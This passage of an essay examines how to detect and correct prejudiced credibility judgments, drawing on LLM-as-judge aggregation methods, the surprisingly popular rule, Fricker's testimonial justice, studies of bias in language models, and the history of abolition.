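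Analysts can partly test for shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) suggests checking whether the judges' verdicts remain correlated after allowing for uncertainty about the right answers. This could reveal partly shared errors, but it would miss the two judges who always agree, because the estimated right answers would be their shared verdicts and no correlation would remain.

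A safer approach is to choose judges that rely on different kinds of evidence. Hui and Walter give the example of an X-ray and a blood test. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* takes this approach to a cattle disease, pairing an antibody test with a test for the bacterium's DNA. Two language models that read the same complaint rely on the same evidence, much like two people reading one X-ray.

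Language models also learn from much of the same text. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, therefore allow the models' errors to be related in any way. They prove that the models' answers are then consistent with any share of the claims being true, from 0% to 100%, because the models might be giving the same mix of answers to true and false claims. Assuming that true claims get at least as many yes answers as false ones doesn't narrow this range. An analyst needs some outside information about how accurate the models are.

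### The surprisingly popular answer

Another way to find a correct minority is to ask people what they think others will say. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) start with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. The *surprisingly popular* rule selects the answer that gets more support than people on average predicted.

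Suppose 30% of residents say a practice harms people and 70% say it does not. The majority predict that 10% will report harm, and the minority predict 20%. The average prediction is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%.

The actual figure is 30%, so "harm" wins, although it would lose a vote by more than two to one. If people made the same predictions about the late buses, the rule would also select the three night workers' answer over that of the other seven residents.

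To see why the rule can work, suppose 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. If people know these figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, they will predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60% say yes. This is fewer than predicted, so the rule selects "no". Prelec and colleagues prove that under such conditions the rule always selects the best answer given the evidence people have.

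The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 yes-or-no judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In the art test, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, while the professionals' majority verdict was right only 10% of the time. The rule classified a work as expensive with about a quarter of the votes, rather than half.

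But the rule can select a false belief in the same way. Suppose 5% of residents believe that the city's new buses cause cancer, and people predict on average that 2% will say so. The belief is more popular than predicted, so the rule selects it, although 95% of residents reject it. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people know how common the belief would be if it were true and if it were false. Here they have underestimated how far a rumor has spread. The votes and predictions alone don't show whether a surprisingly large minority has special knowledge or has heard the same rumor.

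Prejudice can also distort the predictions. If the majority think that people affected by the practice always complain, they may predict that 45% will report harm. If the minority predict 40%, the average prediction is 43.5%. The 30% who report harm would then fall below the prediction, so the method would reject the answer it would have selected before.

The rule also needs information that most aggregators don't have, because people who comment on a bus service seldom predict what others will write. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested language models with a version of the rule that estimated the missing predictions from correlations between the models' answers, but it did no better than a majority vote. A campaign group could also cheat by predicting less support for its favored answer than it expects. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for honest predictions to discourage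 this.

### When later events show who was right

In Flint, lead measurements eventually supported residents whom officials had dismissed. A city can start to choose between the explanations in the first table by investigating even a few old claims, but it matters which ones.

| Claims the city investigates | Share true, A | Share true, B, if hearers discounted it | Share true, B, if it is less accurate |
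|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that hearers believed | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Claims that hearers did not believe | 15% | 40% | 6% |

If hearers discounted B, the claims they believed were equally accurate for both groups. A city that followed up only those claims might conclude that it had treated the groups fairly. The discount shows up among the claims hearers did not believe, where 40% of B's were true and only 15% of A's. Institutions tend to investigate claims they already find credible, so they may never see this evidence.

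The city wouldn't need many checks. Among 20 claims from B that hearers did not believe, it should find about eight true ones if B is as accurate as A, but only one if hearers treated both groups alike. It should choose the claims at random, because the easiest ones to check may not be typical.

Researchers who use AI to label large collections of text already do something similar. Egami and Shin describe established methods that combine AI labels for every text with trusted labels for a random sample, and that require no assumptions about the AI's errors. Rydevik and colleagues similarly propose supporting a large Hui–Walter study with a smaller study of animals whose infection status is known.

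Sometimes the city can't check B's claims but knows something about the system's accuracy from elsewhere, such as a trial in another city. Chen and colleagues show how to turn this into limits on how often B is right. If the system believes a share *w* of the claims, including at least a share *a* of the true ones, and rejects at least a share *b* of the false ones, then the share that is true lies between

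(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* and *w*/*a*.

For B, *w* is 0.40. If the system believes at least half of B's true claims and rejects at least 85% of its false ones, B is right between 29% and 80% of the time. Both 33% and 60% are in that range, so the city still couldn't tell whether B deserves less belief. If it knew that the system believes exactly 60% of B's true claims and 10% of its false ones, it could calculate the answer:

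(0.40 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 0.60.

Chen and colleagues used three language models to label toxic comments. Using separate information about each model's accuracy gave them a range about half as wide as counting the models' votes did.

Even complete information about who was right wouldn't show why hearers disbelieved B. In an experiment by Bohren and colleagues, people acted as employers and offered wages to workers who had answered a set of questions. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better (the difference was not statistically significant). When the researchers asked, the employers said they expected much worse results from Americans, and they changed their offers after learning the true averages. Someone who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded instead that they disliked Americans.

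The city could restore B's credibility without knowing why hearers discounted B, but it would probably need to know why to stop them from doing it again. Correct information helps people with mistaken beliefs, but it may not change the minds of those whose beliefs rest on dislike.

### Which methods work for moral claims

Suppose members of B say that a custom is degrading and ought to end. No record or measurement will show whether they are right.

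The Hui–Walter method assumes that there is a true answer and that at least one judge is better than chance at finding it. For tuberculosis, researchers can dismiss the mirror-image solution, which swaps the true and false answers, because they have outside evidence that the tests work. That solution is much harder to dismiss for a moral question, because most people in a society could be wrong about it. People also learn their moral views from one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, as the method requires. I see little prospect of using it for moral questions.

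Prelec and colleagues say their rule can handle questions whose answers nobody can verify, including questions about public policy, history and law, but they tested it only on questions with known answers, none of them moral. The rule might draw attention to a minority who understand a harm that others overlook. It would also select as correct the view that some group deserves fewer rights if 5% of people held that view and people predicted, on average, that 2% would. For moral claims, the rule is probably best used to pick out minority views that deserve a closer look.

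Later generations learned whom to believe from earlier ones, so their agreement shows only that a view prevailed. Later opinion is therefore no substitute for later events, even though many people whom their contemporaries ignored have come to look right. The *ProgressGym* tests also measure only whether a view prevailed.

Later events can still settle the factual claims within a moral argument. If members of B say the custom makes girls leave school early, attendance records may show whether it does. The city could use such checks to decide how far to trust B on matters it can't check. If B's factual reports prove as accurate as A's, a general belief that members of B exaggerate is no longer a good reason to discount what they say about being degraded.

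This also assumes that people who are reliable about attendance are reliable about degradation. That seems reasonable when they are describing their own experience. Their reliability about attendance is weaker support for their conclusion that the custom ought to end, because a careful witness can still be a poor judge of what is right. To assess that conclusion, people generally have to compare it with their other moral judgments and principles and revise whichever fit badly, a process philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*.

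## Correction by consistency, new experience and protest

A council that discounts what members of group B say about a degrading custom could check whether doing so conflicts with its other moral judgments. But it learned both the discounting and those judgments from the same society, so it may be checking one prejudice against another.

### If every view is biased

The philosopher Louise Antony called a general version of this problem the *bias paradox*. From the 1980s, feminist scholars argued that nobody sees the world impartially, since everyone learns about it from a particular position. They also criticized male philosophers for their bias. As Antony (2022) explains in *The Importance of Being Partial*, the first argument seems to undermine the second. If impartiality is impossible, it is hard to say what is wrong with the men's view except that it is theirs. Heikes (2004), in *The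 bias paradox*, adds that the problem arises for anyone, feminist or not, who gives up on absolute neutrality but still thinks some perspectives are better than others.

Antony answers that people need biases to learn. A child hears too few sentences to work out a language's grammar from them alone, so the child must start with a tendency to consider some grammars and ignore others. That bias is good because it leads children to the truth in the world they live in. But a bias that helps in one setting can mislead in another. Most adults agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. This readiness to generalize about dangerous things does little harm when people are avoiding ticks, but it can also lead them to judge all Muslims by a few terrorists.

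On this account, one bias is worse than another if it takes people further from the truth in the environment where they use it. The city can apply that test to reports of missing buses. The test is much less useful for the custom, because the people applying it may have to rely on the bias they are testing.

Antony also suggests that no group with a common interest should control an inquiry, a rule people can apply without knowing the answer in advance. For example, tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking, because they want a particular result. By the same rule, the bus company should not write the reference standard for complaints about its own buses, however honest its staff are.

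### Repairing the ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. If he was right, a hearer can find a prejudice without a neutral standpoint, as long as some of the hearer's beliefs are sound enough to rely on while examining the rest.

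Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made central to moral philosophy, works this way. An official might believe that a witness's word deserves the weight the evidence supports, and also that women exaggerate their injuries. If he then learns that X-rays confirm women's complaints of broken bones as often as men's, the simplest way to make his beliefs consistent is to stop believing that women exaggerate.

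Critics can also hold people to standards they already claim to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Feminism* describes feminists who hold philosophers to their claim that a theory is universal by asking whether people of every social position could use it. Similarly, if the organizers of a consultation promise to consider every response, they fail to meet their own standard if their software gives some responses no weight.

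But the official could make his beliefs consistent in other ways. He could decide that broken bones are a special case, or that a woman's word deserves less weight whatever the evidence. Consistency requires him to change something, but it doesn't determine what.

### A prejudice that fits together

Some prejudices contain no inconsistency. Lowe traces both prejudice against speakers and prejudice against what they say to *ideology*, a system of ideas and attitudes about how society should be organized. Suppose an ideology includes a false belief about how some group behaves. When members of the group deny it, a hearer can either drop the belief or decide that they are lying. An ideology that survives will therefore tend to include both the false belief and a reason to distrust the people best placed to correct it.

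Even a hearer who reasons flawlessly can end up more prejudiced. Suppose two hearers think the members of B may be either honest or exaggerators. If the members are honest, each has a 90% chance of calling the custom degrading if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If they are exaggerators, they will call it degrading either way. Five members call it degrading, and both hearers update by Bayes' rule.

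| | Custom is degrading: before | After | Members of B exaggerate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearer who trusts B | 50% | 92% | 5% | 15% |
| Hearer who distrusts B | 5% | 8% | 50% | 97% |

The second hearer has learned almost nothing about the custom and has become nearly certain that B exaggerates. Neither hearer has made a mistake in logic or arithmetic. To change the second hearer's mind, someone would need evidence that doesn't rest on B's word, or a way to show that what B's members say about such things depends on the facts.

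Lowe therefore wants hearers to look outward and criticize the ideology that makes both the speaker and the story seem unbelievable. Lowe proposes a research program on how to do this, not a finished method, but the table suggests where to begin. The belief that B exaggerates and the belief that the custom is harmless support each other, so a critic should look for evidence about one that doesn't assume the other.

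### The virtue of testimonial justice

Fricker's remedy is a virtue she calls *testimonial justice*. The hearer first suspects that prejudice has affected a judgment, which takes some awareness of how both people's social identities affect the conversation. The hearer then neutralizes the effect. Fricker's guiding ideal, quoted in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other* (Carmona, 2022), is to raise the speaker's credibility to the level it would have had without the prejudice. For Cal, who was 70% confident in Elspeth's directions, that level is 85%. If he can't tell how much to raise it, Fricker allows him to hold his opinion more loosely, suspend judgment or look for more evidence, for example by asking someone else the way.

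Fricker identifies two resources for correcting a prejudice. One is a clash between what hearers believe and how they perceive people. The feminist who reacts badly to female candidates can use her beliefs to correct her reaction. Perceptions can also correct beliefs, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains using Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes that Jim did wrong by escaping from slavery, but he also sees Jim as a fellow human being, and this better perception can correct his belief.

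The other resource is familiarity with the speaker. Someone who distrusts a stranger because of an accent may lose that distrust after an hour's conversation, without needing to examine themselves.

Language models have a rough counterpart to the first resource, consistency. A model may endorse equal treatment when asked and still give the same report less weight under one name than another, and a developer can compare its stated view with the weight it gives each report. Familiarity is harder to reproduce, because a system that reads each consultation response once has no continuing contact with the people who wrote them.

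The city's software could still ask questions. Carmona imagines a physics teacher, Magan, who assumes that girls aren't interested in physics. After a group presentation, he gets the impression that Neetu, the only girl in the class, didn't understand the project as a whole. Before grading her, he asks a question she could answer only if she understood it, and she answers well. This works even if he doesn't suspect himself of prejudice, as long as he makes a habit of asking. The software could similarly ask everyone who reports missing buses for dates, which would give the night worker a chance to produce her list.

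Carmona's larger complaint is that Fricker leaves hearers to correct themselves alone. The person they misjudge should take part in the correction, as Neetu did.

### Whether people can see their own prejudices

Benjamin Sherman doubts that Fricker's virtue is attainable. In *The Inevitability of Aiming for Virtue*, Madva (2019) sets out Sherman's objection and replies to it. Psychologists have found that people tend to think their own judgments more objective than they are, which is called the *bias blind spot*. Sherman infers that "your own present judgments will always seem correct to you". A hearer who stops to reflect will therefore probably approve of the original judgment, and may hold it more firmly than before.

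Madva replies that "always" is wrong. Many people notice an uncomfortable gap between their principles and their reactions, and some learn to treat it as a warning. The virtue also doesn't have to be perfect to be worth pursuing, just as basketball players practice free throws although nobody makes every shot.

There is some experimental support for this. In one study, participants saw a photograph of a Black man with a caption such as "Arrived at work an hour late", and had to choose between explanations such as "a power cut reset his alarm" and "he is irresponsible". With practice, explanations based on circumstances came to mind more easily and racial stereotypes less easily. Madva would like to see larger replications. Other researchers have used games to reduce the bias blind spot.

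Fricker held that correction has to begin with self-reflection. Madva gives up this claim and thinks people seldom begin to reflect without a push from outside. A man who doubts that police brutality is real may reconsider only when he sees it. In a field experiment, canvassers who talked with voters on their doorsteps reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Madva's view seems right, and it makes Sherman's objection less damaging, because people who can't find their prejudices by looking inward may still recognize them when someone else points them out.

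### Condemning a judgment and making it

Models can contradict themselves about fairness in ways that a developer could use. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a procedure earlier researchers had used on people. Each model first read that a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant, and estimated the chance that the man was the pilot. Both models favored the man, more strongly than people had. The models then read that one of the two had talked to air traffic control, and updated their estimates.

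After some unrelated questions, the model read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. A "Person X" said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Claude gave the lowest score for fairness and justness in all 840 of its sessions.

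Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models condemned Person X for using the same kind of statistics that the models had just used. But the models may not have been hypocritical, because in one of the pair's earlier experiments they almost always said that no nurses perform surgery. If that is so, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, and Person X is wrong to rate the man's chances higher.

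The models' responses in a side experiment are harder to excuse. Person X said that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had. Plenty of people who carve pigs are not butchers, so the statistics still matter, but the models condemned this statement as strongly as the one about doctors, while people were more lenient. That experiment didn't collect the models' own estimates, so it can't establish hypocrisy either.

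Suppose a model did contradict itself in this way. A developer could make it consistent by training it either to stop using gender in its estimates or to stop objecting when others do. Both versions would pass a consistency test, so the developer would have to choose between them on moral grounds and, like Neurath's sailors, would be unsure which plank to trust.

### Moral labels without human teachers

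Some researchers use consistency as the goal of training. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, took four open models that developers had trained only to predict text. Each model had to label moral claims as true or false, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", without seeing any human answers. The method, called *Internal Coherence Maximization*, looks for the set of labels with the highest score. In simplified form,

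score = [ln *P*(label 1 | claim 1, all other labels) + … + ln *P*(label *n* | claim *n*, all other labels)] − penalty for contradictions.

The part in brackets measures *mutual predictability*, which is high when the model could have guessed each label from all the others. The penalty applies if, for example, the labels imply both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. The search begins with a few random labels, proposes changes, repairs contradictions and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score.

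On a sample of 2,024 everyday moral claims, the resulting labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, better than those from the chatbot versions of the same models. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people into 8,094 statements. The models failed to affirm a group's rights in 12.0% of cases before the procedure and 4.1% after it, compared with 9.9% for the chatbots. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

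These results are impressive for a method that uses no teacher, but the accuracy figure measures agreement with crowd workers. If the crowd and the model share a prejudice, it counts as correct. The rights test is better in this respect, because human rights belong to everyone equally. But many of its statements describe the world as it is, and a model apparently fails if it agrees that members of some group are arbitrarily detained. A model that accepted refugees' reports of arbitrary detention could therefore lose marks for bias.

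Whether a shared prejudice would survive the procedure depends on how well it predicts the labels. Suppose a model has to label 100 complaints as credible or not. Half come from men and half from women, 80 are true, and nothing in the text shows which ones are true. Suppose also that the model predicts a label with 95% confidence when the other labels follow a simple pattern.

| Labels | Confidence in each label | Score |
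|---|---|---|
| Everyone is credible | 95% | −5.1 |
| Every man is credible and no woman is | 95% | −5.1 |
| The correct answers | 80% for true complaints, 20% for false ones | −50.0 |

None of these sets contains a contradiction. The correct answers score worst because the model can't predict them from any pattern. The other two sets tie, so the choice between them would depend on whatever associations the model picked up from its training text. The method includes mutual predictability because earlier methods that relied on consistency alone often settled on irrelevant features of the text. A speaker's gender can be irrelevant and still make the labels very easy to predict.

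The rights test contains 213 versions of each statement, identical except for the group. The most predictable choice is to label them all alike, so predictability probably favored equality in this test. Real testimony seldom comes in such sets. A developer could create them by adding identity-swapped copies, but that would not remove content prejudice.

### What changed minds about slavery

Elizabeth Anderson has used the history of slavery to study how a society corrects a prejudice that most of its powerful members share. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes her lecture on British abolition, which opens with the slave trader John Newton. Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about his work. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade.

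Newton's case suggests that consistency and experience are not always enough to correct a moral view. He was a devout Christian who had surely heard that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, and as a slave trader he had seen more of what the trade did to people than almost any of his readers would. Yet neither seems to have troubled him until other people made slavery a public controversy.

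Anderson (2015) finds a similar pattern in the United States. Philosophical arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, largely failed against moral biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. *Contentious politics*, in which people challenge an institution through action as well as argument, worked better. In Jamaica, for example, tens of thousands of enslaved people rose in revolt at the end of 1831, and the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire. The order of events doesn't prove that the revolt changed anyone's moral views, since Parliament may also have feared another revolt.

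Protest has an advantage over argument when the audience is prejudiced. Listeners can dismiss an argument because of who is making it, but a strike stops the work whether or not the owner finds the strikers credible. People who organize a movement also provide evidence against the belief that they can't organize one.

People excluded from a moral debate may change the question as well as the answer. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labor after slavery ended. Freed people fought over the terms, and their resistance helped determine what everyone came to understand by freedom. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone they affect can help design and interpret them. A simulation that predicted the end of slavery but used the planters' idea of free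 labor would have missed much of the moral change.

But protest often fails. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown notes that enslaved people attacked slavery in many civilizations, yet a lasting and successful movement against it first arose in eighteenth-century Britain. Protesters can also be wrong. White Americans marched against the desegregation of schools, and an AI system that gave people more credibility whenever they protested would have given these marchers more credibility too.

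### Mixing the people who judge

Anderson's other remedy is to change the institutions in which people judge one another. Christman's *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson* explains why Anderson thinks individual virtue isn't enough. People have unequal access to the marks of credibility, such as education. They favor their own group, and people who spend time together come to see things alike, which psychologists call *shared reality bias*. Each of these habits may be innocent in any one person, but in a segregated society they add up to a credibility deficit for excluded groups, even when the people judging them have done nothing they would recognize as unfair.

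Anderson would therefore try to end the segregation. Madva cites evidence that racially mixed juries consider a wider range of perspectives and recall the facts and testimony of a case more accurately than all-white ones. But the terms on which people meet also matter, and Madva stresses cooperation and equality. A night worker who joins a review panel where nobody listens to her is in much the same position as the marginalized group in Wu's simulations.

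Christman agrees with Anderson but adds that such reforms need support from the people who live under them. Many white Americans never accepted the case for affirmative action, and their resentment made it less effective. City officials who see an audit as a formality could likewise follow every rule about it and ignore its findings.

AI models on a panel also have a form of shared reality, because they learned from much of the same text. Kohli's nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A city that wants the benefits of a mixed jury would do better to add residents to the panel than to add a tenth model.

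### Simulated protest or living objectors

An AI that models humanity's moral development, as coherent extrapolated volition requires, would have to include the effects of protest. Its designers could simulate the protesters, and they could also let living people reject how the system represents them.

Fictional characters can change people's attitudes. Madva describes an online game in which young Hungarians spent twenty minutes making choices as a member of the Roma minority. They reported much less prejudice against Roma afterward, and the effect lasted at least a month. They also became less prejudiced against refugees, whom the game never mentioned. The experiment didn't test whether they would believe what a Roma person told them.

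American abolition is an older example. Some white audiences doubted that Frederick Douglass, the most famous Black abolitionist, had ever been enslaved. Many readers also refused to believe that their fellow Christians could be as cruel as former slaves reported. Yet as Lowe points out, by the 1850s the best-known account of slavery was a novel, *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which readers took seriously as an indictment of slavery itself. If people can take fiction seriously in this way, they might also take a simulated protest seriously, and no one would have to risk prison or death. A simulated protest could also represent people not yet born.

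Another argument for relying on simulation is that people's present objections may be mistaken, since extrapolating their wishes aims to find what they would want if they knew more. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and thinks it is in box A when it is in box B, he would reject the prediction that he wants box B.

But whoever builds the simulation decides whether the protest succeeds, whereas real protesters can surprise even people who think they know how far to trust them. In the DeGroot example, group A gave group B only 0.1 of its trust, and the two groups settled on 30. If the designer adds a protest that raises A's trust in B to 0.5, the consensus moves toward B's view, but only because the designer chose that number. A designer who thought B's protests would annoy people could have made the same protest lower A's trust.

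Simulated protesters also can't correct their own portrayal. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* helped the cause of people it partly misrepresented, and its hero's name later became an insult for a Black person seen as too eager to please white people. Only real readers could object to that portrayal. If a simulated member of group B accepts a description of the group, that doesn't count as consent from anyone in B.

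If living people are to have this power, their objections must not pass through the credibility weights they are objecting to, because those weights count objections least from the group that most needs to make them. Suppose a system starts with a 99% probability that its description of B is fair, and five members of B independently say it isn't. If the system treats each of them as 60% reliable, the probability falls only to 93%. If it treated each of them as 90% reliable, the probability would fall close to zero.

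A better rule would treat a rejection as a vote. If a set share of a group rejects its description, the system has to stop and people have to review the case, however unreliable the system rates the objectors. The threshold should be a share of the group, because a fixed number high enough to stop a few pranksters could keep a small minority from ever triggering a review. Even so, the best-organized members would probably object most, and those with two jobs might never see the description. An organized campaign could also block a correct prediction.

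Fred's case suggests a way to keep the objections without giving up the extrapolation. Someone can tell him where the diamond is, and if the prediction was right, he will then accept box B. An AI could similarly show living members of B the arguments that changed their simulated counterparts' minds and ask whether they are persuaded. It would be best to ask early. When A discounted B in the DeGroot example, B conceded more in the first round than in all later rounds combined. The people who supposedly made that first concession are alive now and can say whether they would have made it.
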